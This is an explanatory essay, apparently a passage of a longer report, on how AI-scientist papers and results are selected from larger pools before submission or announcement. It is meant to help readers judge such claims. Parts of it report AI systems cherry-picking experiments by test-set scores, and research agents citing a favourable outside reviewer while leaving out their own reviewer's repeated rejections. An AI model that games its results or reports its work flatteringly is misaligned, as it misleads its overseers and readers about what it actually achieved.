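# How people choose which AI-generated research papers and results to submit or publicize

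## What is being selected, and who selects it?

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers with little or no human editing. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced one of the first, The AI Scientist, in 2024, and universities and start-ups have since built others. Most of them do research on machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. They can produce dozens or hundreds of papers, but the people who run them usually submit or announce only a few. How they choose those few strongly affects what a success shows about the system.

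### From an idea to a finished paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI Scientist's work into four phases. A person supplies a research area or theme. In the first phase, a language model drafts ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. It then searches the literature and discards any idea too close to published work.

In the second phase, the system runs experiments. The newer version writes its own code from scratch and explores many variants in a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its script, results, plots and a record of any error. The system may try to repair a node that crashes or improve one that works. The search has four stages: building a first prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see how much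 it mattered. At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes and picks one as the starting point for the next.

In the third phase, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches the literature again for references. In the fourth, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, produces five reviews of the finished paper and merges them into a set of scores and an accept-or-reject verdict. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, find roughly this sequence in most such systems, though some stop for human approval between phases.

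### What another run costs

A run is one execution of the system, from a starting idea to a finished paper or result. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), who first described the tree-searching version (AI Scientist-v2), say a run takes several hours, with a limit of 15 hours. Costs vary widely between systems. *NanoResearch* (2026) reports about $6 per topic for AI Scientist-v2, while *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports an average of $3,765 and two to three days for one research cycle of its own system. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system of that name, which the company Analemma ran in public for 417 hours, produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. It produced a paper every two and a half hours on average because many projects ran in parallel.

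These prices are not directly comparable. The $6 figure comes from the developers of a rival system, who used their own topics and assumed a price for computing time, and the most expensive system does far more testing per paper. But even $3,765 is little compared with a human project, which takes months of somebody's salary. A human team that starts again pays nearly the full price a second time and cannot forget how the first attempt went, whereas someone using an AI scientist system only has to restart the program. The money that Analemma spent would buy about 49 cycles of ScientistTwo, or about 30,000 runs of AI Scientist-v2 at the *NanoResearch* price.

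The effort of reading papers does not fall as fast as the cost of generating them. Nobody is going to read 30,000 papers carefully, so when a system generates papers cheaply, people need quick ways to choose among them, and some of these are also programs.

Starting again can be useful because it seldom gives the same paper. A language model picks each word partly by chance, and the small networks it trains in its experiments start from random numbers. The starting value used to generate this randomness is called the seed. With a different seed, the same idea can lead to different code, results and papers. Within a single run, the AI Scientist also repeats its best experiments with several seeds to calculate an average and a spread. The error bars in the finished paper come from those repeats, so they don't reflect the manuscripts that other runs produced from the same idea.

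The operator is the person or team that launches the runs and decides which outputs to release. An orchestrator is a program or agent that launches several runs and can choose among their outputs. The pool is the full set of candidates from which the published one came, and n is its size. Best-of-n selection means producing n candidates and putting forward only the one or few that a person or program judged best.

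One real pool illustrates how far the best candidate can be from a typical one. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the edition of Lu and colleagues' article that includes its long supplement, lists a batch of papers from the older version of the AI Scientist on how small networks suddenly begin to generalise late in training. The system started with 51 ideas and completed 25 papers for about $250. The Automated Reviewer gave the papers an average score of 3.4 and the best one a 5, which means "borderline accept" on its scale. Anyone who saw only the best paper would think the system's typical paper was a good deal better than it was.

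### The points of choice in one project

Suppose a small company wants to know how mislabelled photographs affect image classifiers. Its AI scientist system drafts 30 ideas. A researcher keeps four, and an orchestrator runs each with ten seeds, for a total of 40 runs. Six runs crash, and the other 34 each produce a paper.

| Point of choice | Who or what chooses | When | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
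| Ideas to run | A researcher | Before the runs | 30 ideas | 4 |
| Best version of the experiment | The system | Inside each run | Dozens of nodes | 1 per stage |
| Ranking of finished papers | The orchestrator | After the runs | 34 papers | 5 |
| Papers to submit | A researcher | After the runs | 5 papers | 2 |
| Result to announce | The press office | After the runs | 2 papers | 1 |

When the researcher picks four of the 30 ideas, no results exist yet, so she cannot favour a lucky outcome. But part of any later success is due to her judgement, because an idea that a knowledgeable person thinks is feasible is more likely to work than one picked at random.

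Within-run selection is the system's own choice of which experiments or results go into its paper. The published settings of AI Scientist-v2 allow it up to 57 nodes to choose from in a run, with 21 in one stage of the search and 12 in each of the other three. Luo and colleagues examined how AI Scientist-v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, make this choice. They built an artificial task, sorting strings of symbols by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. In both systems, the mechanism that decided which experiments to report had access to scores on the test data, which researchers normally hold back until the end. It favoured experiments with high test scores even where the training or validation results were weak. In a human researcher, this would be the well-known fault of reporting whichever analysis came out best. In an automated run,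 though, the discarded nodes remain in the logs if the operator keeps them.

Between-run selection happens after the runs have ended, when the operator or orchestrator chooses among the finished papers. In the invented company, the orchestrator scores all 34 papers and passes on five. The Automated Reviewer could do this scoring. When tested on past conference decisions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 69%, against 66% for human reviewers in a comparable experiment. But it also approved 45% of the papers the conference had rejected, while human reviewers approved 17%. These results suggest that an orchestrator relying on it would pass on many weak papers along with the strong ones.

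*Project APE* generates papers on economic policy and enters them in a tournament against published human work, with a small Google model judging each pairing. A ranking like this doesn't exclude any papers by itself, but it becomes selection when somebody takes the top five and sets aside the other 29.

Next the researcher reads the five and submits two. (People also chose both the ideas and the finished manuscripts before the AI Scientist's three workshop submissions in 2025.) The conference accepts one of the two. Its reviewers also select papers, but the operator does not control them, and outsiders can often look up the acceptance rate. The press office then announces the accepted paper and does not mention the rejected one, so most people will hear only of a single success. Sachs (2026) opens *AI researchers are coming*, a Deutsche Welle news article on the AI Scientist, by telling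 readers that an automated researcher "has produced a paper that meets scientific standards". That is a fair account of the event, but someone who reads no further cannot tell how many papers this one was chosen from.

If a journalist asked how many candidates there had been, the company could truthfully answer 30 ideas, 40 runs, 34 papers, five shortlisted papers or two submissions. For a claim about how well the system works, she needs the 40 runs, because runs that crashed are also part of its performance.

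### Selecting and editing

Lu and colleagues say that people filtered for the most promising outputs at each stage and that nobody modified their workshop papers. Both can be true, because selection determines which papers get read without changing their text. Yamada and colleagues likewise distinguish their own part, which they call "meta-selection", from human intervention in the scientific content.

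Selection can do some of an editor's work. Suppose one draft in ten has all its figures in place and its references intact. An editor could fix any of the ten, while a selector would discard nine and keep the tenth, but a reviewer would see the same tidy paper either way. Something close to this happened with the workshop papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the team screened out drafts with placeholder citations, missing figures or duplicated graphics. A selected paper does establish more than an edited one, because the system produced a clean draft unaided, but readers can't tell from it how many flawed drafts the system also produced.

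Selection and human editing also occur separately. Analemma put all 166 FARS papers on a public page and then submitted a small number of them to a preprint server. People checked that subset for factual accuracy, valid citations and a clear label of AI authorship, but did not change the idea, the experiments, the reported results or the claimed contribution. Because all the papers are public, anyone can compare the submitted ones with the rest. For Carl, a system from the company AutoScience, humans wrote the related-work section and edited several others, according to the AI Scientist's developers, who were competitors. The label "fully AI-generated" therefore describes whether people edited a paper, and a paper that fully deserves it may still have been chosen from fifty.

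### Existence claims and rate claims

How much the other forty-nine matter depends on what the operator wants to show. An existence claim holds that a system can produce at least one output of a given quality. Yamada and colleagues explicitly make such a claim. They asked whether the AI Scientist could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and left the question of how often to future work. One success is enough to establish an existence claim, and no number of failures refutes it. But the judges must have been right about the success, and a larger pool makes it more likely that some paper gets past them by luck.

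A rate claim is a claim that a system produces outputs of a given quality in a stated share of runs. Supporting it requires evaluating all the outputs or a fair sample of them. FARS comes closest to this among the systems mentioned so far. Its developers collected 282 reviews from volunteers, covering 140 of the 166 papers, on a scale where 6 marks the threshold for acceptance at a leading conference. Sixteen papers, or 11.4% of those reviewed, averaged 6. Tang and colleagues warn against relying on this figure because 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, two (about 2%) reached the threshold.

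Even this pool has gaps. The volunteers picked which papers to review, so the 140 are not a random sample. The 166 also include only finished papers, and the share of runs that succeeded would depend on how many projects FARS began. One identifier in the review data is FA0297, which may mean that FARS began many more projects than it completed. Still, readers can use the pool to debate whether the true figure is 2% or 11%, which they could not do with a single selected paper.

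People easily go from claiming "The system wrote a paper that passed peer review" to claiming "The system writes papers that pass peer review." The first is an existence claim, but most people would take the second to describe what usually happens. A laboratory considering handing work to such a system needs to know whether the second claim is true, as does a conference organiser trying to predict the next round of submissions, but the operator may have evidence only for the first.

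Usually, the reader has one good paper and is truthfully told that no human edited it. Nobody has said how many runs there were, who chose among them, or what rule they used. What can the reader infer from the paper without knowing what it was chosen from?

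## How were the AI Scientist's three workshop papers chosen?

Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers generated by the AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They disclosed a good deal about the pool of candidates, but in pieces over about a year. By their fullest count, they chose the three papers from 37 finished drafts, which were based on three ideas that people had picked from 161. One of the three papers scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

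### The workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects cases in which deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) fails to work as people hoped, and it welcomes negative results. Workshops run alongside the main conference and take more preliminary work. This one accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

According to Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, so as not to overburden the reviewers. The team and the organisers also agreed in advance that the team would withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones. The word "Publication" in the title is wrong, since the workshop never published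 the accepted paper.

The *Nature* version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* states that the team submitted to no other venue. The team therefore did not select by venue, which it could have done by sending papers to ten workshops and announcing only the one that accepted them.

The venue did suit the system, however. An experiment that brings no improvement would be of little interest at most workshops, but it was on topic at this one. The team also wrote special instructions for the AI Scientist, naming the workshop and explaining that negative or inconclusive findings were valid contributions. Sakana AI expected criticism of the choice and replied that science needs a place to publish negative results, and that this workshop covered a broader range of topics than most. Both points are reasonable, but the system could still produce a suitable paper even if its experiment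 failed.

### From ideas to manuscripts

Yamada and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the selection in April 2025. They took the workshop's theme from its website and gave it to the system, which generated around twenty ideas, all on core machine learning. They then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before any request, to ask for uses of deep learning in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. The system generated roughly twenty more ideas.

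From these, people picked two core ideas and one applied idea. They looked for ideas that fit the workshop well, had potential interest, and went in different directions. They didn't change the ideas. Choosing at this point saved computing time, because only three ideas had to go through the full system.

The system then ran each idea several times with different seeds, and each run produced its own manuscript. People read the manuscripts for each idea and kept the best one. The submitted papers were:

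- a study of "compositional regularisation", a penalty added during training in the hope that a network would get better at handling new combinations of familiar parts;
- a study of how mislabelled training data affects calibration, meaning how well a network's stated confidence matches its real accuracy;
- a study of the difficulties of recognising crop pests in photographs.

All three of the chosen ideas led to a submission. By this account, the team discarded manuscripts but never a whole idea whose experiments had gone badly, so the selection was milder than it could have been.

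According to the report's list of contributions, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Tjarko Lange and Shengran Hu read "many AI-generated papers to select submissions" and checked the code behind them. All three had helped to build the system. They work in machine learning and would have a good idea of what reviewers in the field object to, so their selection was probably much better than a random draw.

The April report doesn't give the number of seeds. It refers to "multiple" runs and "multiple" manuscripts, and its tables of settings list the limits on nodes and running time but not how many times the team ran each idea. A reader in 2025 could tell that the three papers came from a larger pool, but not whether that pool held ten manuscripts or several hundred.

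### The later count

The long edition of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* fills much of this gap. Its supplement gives the following counts.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Attempts at the experiment | Finished drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared with the next row) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Mislabelled data and calibration | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Rejected |
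| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Rejected |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | |

The 25 core ideas roughly fit the earlier "around twenty", but 136 applied ideas is far more than "roughly twenty". The team may have generated applied ideas in several rounds and described only one round in 2025, though this is a guess. The exact counts are probably more reliable than the approximate ones. If the exact counts are right, people picked the pest idea from about seven times as many ideas as the team first reported.

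The team chose the data for that paper as well as the idea. Data from outside the standard collections often needs preparation by hand, so the team first took several datasets from the website Kaggle, including pest photographs and chest X-rays. It then looked through the 136 ideas for one that suited the pest photographs. None of this is editing, but Sakana AI left out the choice of ideas, the changed prompt and the choice of data when it announced that people "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers.

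The supplement's account of the selection doesn't give the number of seeds either, only the number of "experimental attempts", which was 8, 6 and 16 in the three cases. The developers don't say whether each attempt had its own seed. The draft counts also don't fit the earlier description of one manuscript per seed, because eight attempts led to 24 drafts in one case and 16 attempts led to only six in another.

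The system may have written up many of the attempts, some of them more than once, or the team may have chosen one attempt for each idea and then had the system write it up 24, seven or six times. The supplement's notation fits the second explanation slightly better, because it shows the eight attempts narrowing to one and then the 24 drafts narrowing to one.

If all 24 drafts describe the same experiment, the team could only pick the best-written account of fixed results, and only the choice among the eight attempts could favour a lucky result. If the drafts describe different attempts, people were choosing results and prose together, so the choice among drafts could favour a lucky result too. Even in this unusually well-documented case, an outsider can't tell whether the successful paper was the best of eight experiments or the best of 24 papers.

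The paper that succeeded was also chosen from 24 drafts, compared with seven and six for the two that failed. Three papers are too few to tell whether having more drafts helped.

### What counted as the best draft

The developers described how they chose the papers differently in three accounts. Sakana AI announced that the team had submitted what it thought were the "top 3", considering diversity and quality. A few weeks later, Yamada and colleagues wrote that they had judged the manuscripts on overall coherence and scientific quality. In their *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues listed three criteria: the idea had to fit the workshop's topic, the code had to implement the idea correctly and run without errors, and the formatting had to be correct.

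The supplement describes the procedure for applying these criteria. People first checked that an idea matched the call for papers and was feasible for current language models. They then discarded attempts that had broken code, had a design that did not reflect the hypothesis, or produced no working result in the early stages of the search. Last, they checked the drafts for missing references, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and excess length.

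Discarding drafts with missing figures mostly removes clerical failures, and the drafts that pass could be good or bad science. Such a check gives a different impression from a search for the best paper, in which someone tries to predict what the reviewers will like and is more likely to end up with a paper that does well.

The team probably used both pass-or-fail checks and ranking. Pass-or-fail checks can leave any number of drafts. If the team had used only these checks, exactly one draft for each idea would have had to pass, and the total would have had to match the number agreed with the organisers. That could happen by chance, but it's more likely that people ranked the drafts that passed and chose the top one for each idea, as the team wrote in 2025.

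The submitted papers also show that the checks were not very strict. The final inspection was supposed to catch question marks left in place of references, but the paper on mislabelled data, which Yamada and colleagues reprint with their own comments in the margin, has three in one sentence, one for each dataset it names. It also reports an accuracy of 85% where its own graph shows 75%. Sakana AI mentions checking for "excessive missing citations", so the team may have considered three acceptable. But the team chose this draft from seven, which suggests that clean drafts were rare.

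The requirement that the code match the idea also seems to have been loose. The original plan for the successful paper was to run tests on two standard benchmarks, then on machine translation and other practical tasks. The finished paper tests only short sums. It also describes a penalty on the network's hidden states (its running memory of what it has read so far), but the code applied the penalty to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each input symbol). The developers noticed this mismatch and warned that the description could mislead readers.

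### What the reviewers knew

Accounts of what reviewers were told differ somewhat. Yamada and colleagues write that reviewers were told in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, though not which ones, and that they could decline to review such papers. In the same list of steps, they write that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review. Lu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that reviewers knew a small number of submissions *were* AI-generated. Sakana AI gives the number as three of 43, but does not make clear whether reviewers were told this.

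The simplest way to reconcile these is that reviewers had a general warning beforehand and heard the details of Sakana AI's experiment afterwards. The warning could have lowered the scores by making some reviewers more suspicious, or raised them by leading those most opposed to AI-generated papers to opt out.

None of these descriptions mentions telling the reviewers that the three papers came from a larger pool. Telling them would have been unusual, since human authors don't tell reviewers about their abandoned drafts. Reviewers are supposed to judge the paper in front of them, which they could do without knowing how many others existed.

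### The scores and the missing decision

The paper on compositional regularisation received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. On the workshop's scale, 6 means "marginally above acceptance threshold" and 7 means "good paper, accept". The paper's average put it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The other two papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and the third did not reply. One gave the paper a 7 and was confident in the assessment. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which means the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Both liked the analysis of a negative result and asked for wider experiments.

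The organisers skipped the meta-review, in which they would normally have weighed the reviews and made the final decision, because the team was going to withdraw the paper anyway. Sakana AI acknowledged that a meta-reviewer could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers later said they would "in all likelihood" have accepted it. Strictly speaking, the paper only earned scores that usually lead to acceptance. The *Nature* abstract accurately states only that the manuscript "passed the first round of peer review", whereas a table in the April 2025 report marks the paper "Accepted".

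At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted. Only one of the AI Scientist's three was accepted, even though people had picked them from 37 drafts. This could easily be bad luck, since three submissions that each had a 70% chance would get one acceptance or none about one time in five. But the result gives no reason to think that the selected papers were better than what people usually send to this workshop.

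The developers' verdict was close to the reviewers'. In their internal review, Yamada and colleagues gave the successful paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards (a borderline accept) and 4 out of 10 by main-conference standards (a borderline reject). They thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### The overlap between training and test data

The developers also found a serious flaw in the successful paper. Its experiment trained small networks to work out sums such as 3+4 and tested whether the penalty helped them with combinations they had never seen. This only works if the test expressions are missing from the training data, and according to the paper, all 200 were. But the code drew both sets at random from the same small pool of expressions without checking for overlap. When Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, about 57% of the test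 set overlapped with the training set.

The true figure is probably much higher. The code they print combines two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, which gives 81 expressions per operator, or 162 for the two operators used in their check. The training set is 1,000 random draws from those 162, so the chance that a given expression is never drawn is (161/162)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.2%. Nearly every test question should therefore also appear in the training data. With all four arithmetic operators, about 95% still would.

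The team probably got 57% by counting each shared expression once but dividing by all 200 test questions, including repeats. If you draw 200 questions from 162 expressions, many repeat, and on average you get about 115 different ones. Dividing 115 by 200 gives about 57%.

If this is right, the experiment barely tested new combinations. The paper's main finding, that the penalty doesn't help networks generalise, may still be true, but this experiment is very weak evidence for it. The developers' own follow-up shows that the original scores meant little. When they replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, the plain network's accuracy fell from 85% to zero. A version with an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, fell from 100% to 56%.

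Neither published review mentions the overlap, which is understandable because the paper described the test expressions as new. To find the overlap, the reviewers would have had to inspect the code or work out how few expressions there were. The people who selected the paper had checked its code, but it is unclear whether they found the problem before or after submitting. Choosing drafts for coherence and tidy presentation does not screen out this kind of fault, because a draft with contaminated test data can look as good as one without.

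### How the selection was reported

How much a reader learns about the selection depends on where they look. Sakana AI's announcement makes clear that people looked through the generated papers and picked three, but it doesn't indicate how many there were. The abstract of the April 2025 report describes "submitting three fully autonomous manuscripts" and doesn't mention a choice. The report's list of methods begins by stating that the team "generated three complete manuscripts". Only the following section describes the two batches of ideas, the repeated runs and the discarded manuscripts.

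The sentence in the methods list is defensible, since the system did generate those three papers, but someone who stopped reading there would conclude that the AI Scientist wrote only three papers and one of them succeeded. Leaving out the selection matters more in the list than in the abstract, because a careful reader would go to the list to find out how the experiment worked.

The *Nature* article is more open about the filtering in its main text than in its abstract. In the main text, Lu and colleagues mention the filtering before they give any scores. They argue that the papers would have existed without it, at greater cost, and refer readers to the supplement for details. The abstract refers to "the manuscript generated by this AI system", as though there had been only one. It gives the 70% acceptance rate, which indicates that the bar was fairly low, but leaves out the selection and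 the two rejected papers.

The *Nature* version also makes weaker claims about being first than the long edition does. The long edition calls the result "the first instance" of a fully AI-generated paper getting through peer review, and the system "the first pipeline" to automate the whole research process. The *Nature* version calls them "an example" and "a pipeline". *Nature* has made the referees' reports available, and they may show whether the referees asked for these changes. Both versions describe the filtering in almost the same words, though.

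News coverage tends to leave out the larger pool from which the three submissions were chosen. The trade publication HealthManagement.org ends *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* (2026) with a fair list of the system's weaknesses, including that "only one of three submitted papers" reached the threshold. The Deutsche Welle article mentioned earlier opens with only the successful paper.

The developers accurately report, as a limitation, that one of the three papers passed review. This is the success rate of papers that experts had already picked, though most readers will take it as a frank admission that the system fails two times out of three. One in 37 would also be wrong as the system's success rate, because the other 34 drafts never went to reviewers, and some of them might have passed.

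## What do other developers disclose about the results they chose to show?

Sakana AI and its partners took a year to give numbers for the pool from which they chose the AI Scientist's results. Developers of other systems mostly report a single count, such as three accepted papers, one conference acceptance, seven runs, or 722 manuscripts. Each count covers what the developer put forward, which may or may not be everything the system produced. Such a count can support a claim that a system can produce a certain result, but a claim about how often it does so also requires counting the failures. A few projects make the failures visible, either by fixing the tasks before the runs or by releasing the whole pool.

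### Acceptances by workshops and conferences

Autoscience's Carl has a better record than the AI Scientist at the same conference. The company submitted four papers to ICLR 2025 workshops and three were accepted, according to Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*. Because this count includes the rejected paper, readers can compare it with human authors' acceptance rates. *Zochi Publishes a Paper*, an announcement by the rival company Intology, puts the acceptance rate for workshops at this level at roughly 60–70%. At those rates, four average submissions would have a 48–65% chance of at least three acceptances. Carl's papers therefore did about as well as ordinary workshop papers, if the tracks they entered were typical. They may not have been, because AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers*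 (2025) places them in the Tiny Papers track, which takes very short papers.

The success rate of three out of four counts only submitted papers. It would be the same whether Carl wrote only those four or the company picked them from forty. Some of the credit also belongs to the people who worked on the papers. AI News described "minimal human involvement", while Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes "varying levels of human input".

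In April 2025, Autoscience reported that an ICLR workshop track had also accepted a full-length paper by Carl. The company told Buntz that people had made only minor edits to the paper's citations and formatting, so it is better evidence of what Carl can do unaided than papers that people edited more heavily. But it is hard to add this paper to the earlier ratio without knowing how many full-length papers the company submitted. The ratio would rise to four out of five if it submitted one, and fall to four out of ten if it submitted six.

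Autoscience called Carl the "first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research". Intology claimed a first for a more demanding kind of venue, and the long edition of the AI Scientist article also claimed a first. Scientific American notes that Autoscience says workshops accepted its papers before the AI Scientist's. A single example is enough to support such a claim, so companies competing to be first have little reason to publish how many papers they chose from, even if they have nothing to hide.

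Intology announced that a paper by Zochi, its AI scientist system, had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings are much harder to get into than a workshop. Intology wrote that Zochi had passed peer review "independently", but people took part at several points. According to Scientific American, they verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also lists human involvement in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and writing the reply to reviewers.

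During internal review and verification, people can stop a paper from being submitted without changing a word of it. If Zochi wrote only one paper, and people checked and submitted it, there was no selection between runs. If it wrote twenty and only one passed the checks, the ACL reviewers would still have seen the same paper. The acceptance is consistent with either case, and the lack of a figure for how many papers Zochi wrote is not evidence that people selected one from a larger set.

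The number of attempts matters more when reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If ACL is similar, one acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's quality and a much noisier measure of the system that produced it. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. They describe this as a weakness of the method and do not accuse any developer of doing it.

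*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a similar success more cautiously. Its developers used a system of the same name to help extend a method of training neural networks, then submitted "a single paper" to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it for a main talk. They stress that researchers produced the paper using the system as a tool, with thorough checking and editing. They claim less for the system than Intology does for Zochi, so the missing part of the pool matters less, because readers are unlikely to infer how often unaided software succeeds from a paper that its human authors present as their own.

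### The featured discoveries of Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, presented its system, Kosmos, through discoveries rather than accepted papers. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. Its agents then analyse the data and search the literature, sharing what they find through a common store of information that the developers call a world model. The system writes up each key discovery as a report. The company's technical report, *Kosmos* (2025), describes seven runs.

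The figures in its opening summary have different bases. The amounts of code written and literature read are for an average run. The estimate of how long an expert would need for the same work covers the seven runs in the report and assumes 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis notebook. The accuracy figures come from expert scientists' checks of 102 statements in three reports.

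Only the accuracy figures measure how often Kosmos is right, but they measure it per statement, and a report can be mostly accurate without containing a discovery that anybody wants. The 102 statements also come from only three reports, so for judging how much Kosmos varies from one report to the next, the sample is closer to three than to 102. Statements in the same report often depend on the same data and analysis steps, and one early mistake could make a dozen of them false.

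The developers call the three reports "representative", a word that fits more than one way of choosing them. If they drew the reports at random, or matched them to the usual length and subject before anyone had checked the contents, the accuracy figures should carry over to other reports. If somebody read a stack of reports and picked three that seemed typical, the figures depend on that person's judgement.

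A developer introducing a new tool will naturally describe what it did well, as Kosmos's developer did with the seven runs. These runs show that Kosmos can produce findings that scientists consider worth reporting. Estimating how often a new user would get such a finding requires knowing how many other runs there were and how they turned out.

Users can find out, though. Edison made the system available on its platform from the first day, according to the company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). A laboratory could run ten of its own datasets once each and count the useful reports. That count would be a better guide to the laboratory's own prospects than the full history of Edison's runs, which used other people's data and questions.

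### Mathematical results

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Apart from the late-2026 study with 936 papers, no other developer discussed here has put forward nearly as many at once. The number released doesn't measure reliability, because 722 manuscripts could come from 800 attempts or from 80,000, but readers can easily mistake a collection this large for a complete record.

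Selection does less damage in mathematics than in machine learning experiments. If someone trains a network 50 times and publishes the best result, the published score is probably too high, because luck helped produce it. A correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it, so a reader who can check it doesn't need to know about those attempts to decide whether the theorem is true. A single correct manuscript, if someone competent has checked it, can therefore establish an existence claim more firmly than a workshop acceptance does.

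The pool that results were chosen from matters for judging what the model can do. A mathematician deciding whether to give it a problem would want to know what share of problems it solves and how many wrong proofs she would have to read to find a right one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports results from a fixed-budget run separately from the total across all attempts in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 mathematics problems. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (about 3%) in the fixed-budget run. Counting all attempts, the reported total is five (about 7%).

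Only the first number supports a claim about how often the model succeeds. It is based on a fixed list of problems and a fixed amount of effort, so every problem the model failed to solve lowers the rate. The second number can only rise, because further attempts may add solved problems but never remove any. After enough attempts, it would reflect the persistence of the people trying as much as the model's ability. The second number is better evidence of what the model can solve at all, because it includes solutions that the fixed budget was too small to reach.

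If Epoch AI had published only the five, a careful reader would still have seen "five of 68" and might have taken 7% for the success rate. But 68 is the number of problems, and the reader also needs to know how many attempts were made on each.

### Fixing the question before the run

Kirgis and colleagues tried to remove most of the choice about which results to show, instead of disclosing it. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model has learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional compute credits to produce a paper. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.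 Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The question and the graders were fixed beforehand, so nobody could let the agent try twenty topics and report only the one that went well, or look for a lenient venue. The team chose which two human papers to use before seeing what the agent would do with them, and admits that other kinds of research might have given other results.

On a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), the personas paper received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an agent had written the papers and because they had spent months answering the same questions their own way. They also knew where to look for problems. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices" and found that the agent's main examples appeared hand-picked. Africa,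 an expert in the subject, noticed this within-run selection by reading the paper.

The later version, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), states that the findings come from five runs: two pilots, two main runs, and one that repeated an experiment with a different model. The team also lists what people did during the main runs: they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. Twelve collaborators wrote down predictions before the results were in, which made it harder for the team to redefine success afterwards. Their median prediction for a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

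The extension shows why such lists matter. The agents handed in drafts, their own reviewing program rated the drafts "Weak Reject", and the team then gave the agents another day. If the papers had passed, a critic could fairly have said that the team moved the deadline after seeing the first attempt fail. Because the papers failed anyway, the extra day makes the negative result stronger.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of model. In the first version of their paper, Kirgis and colleagues mention dry runs with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and say they chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 because it performed best. Both pilots in the list of five used Opus 4.8, so the list apparently leaves out the dry runs with OpenAI's models. The gap is small and again favours the agents, but it shows how easily researchers can leave early trials out of a count, even when they have just criticised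 others for undisclosed attempts.

The agents were also selective in reporting their work. Of the several AI reviewing tools they could consult, the one built into the setup never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict as important context in their final reports. An operator with too many reports to also read the papers would have got a flattering picture of both agents' work.

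A shadow evaluation produces a fair count, but so far it has covered only two papers. Neither succeeded, which is very weak evidence about the success rate, because a system that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The team could not grade many papers because careful grading took days of an expert's time.

### Releasing the whole pool

Developers can disclose failures in a single sentence. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that the developers tried their six-agent system on four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI agents. The developers could truthfully have announced only the published paper. Because they also reported the three failures, readers can see that the system sometimes fails and that it succeeded on one idea in four. The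 sample is too small to establish the system's usual success rate, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

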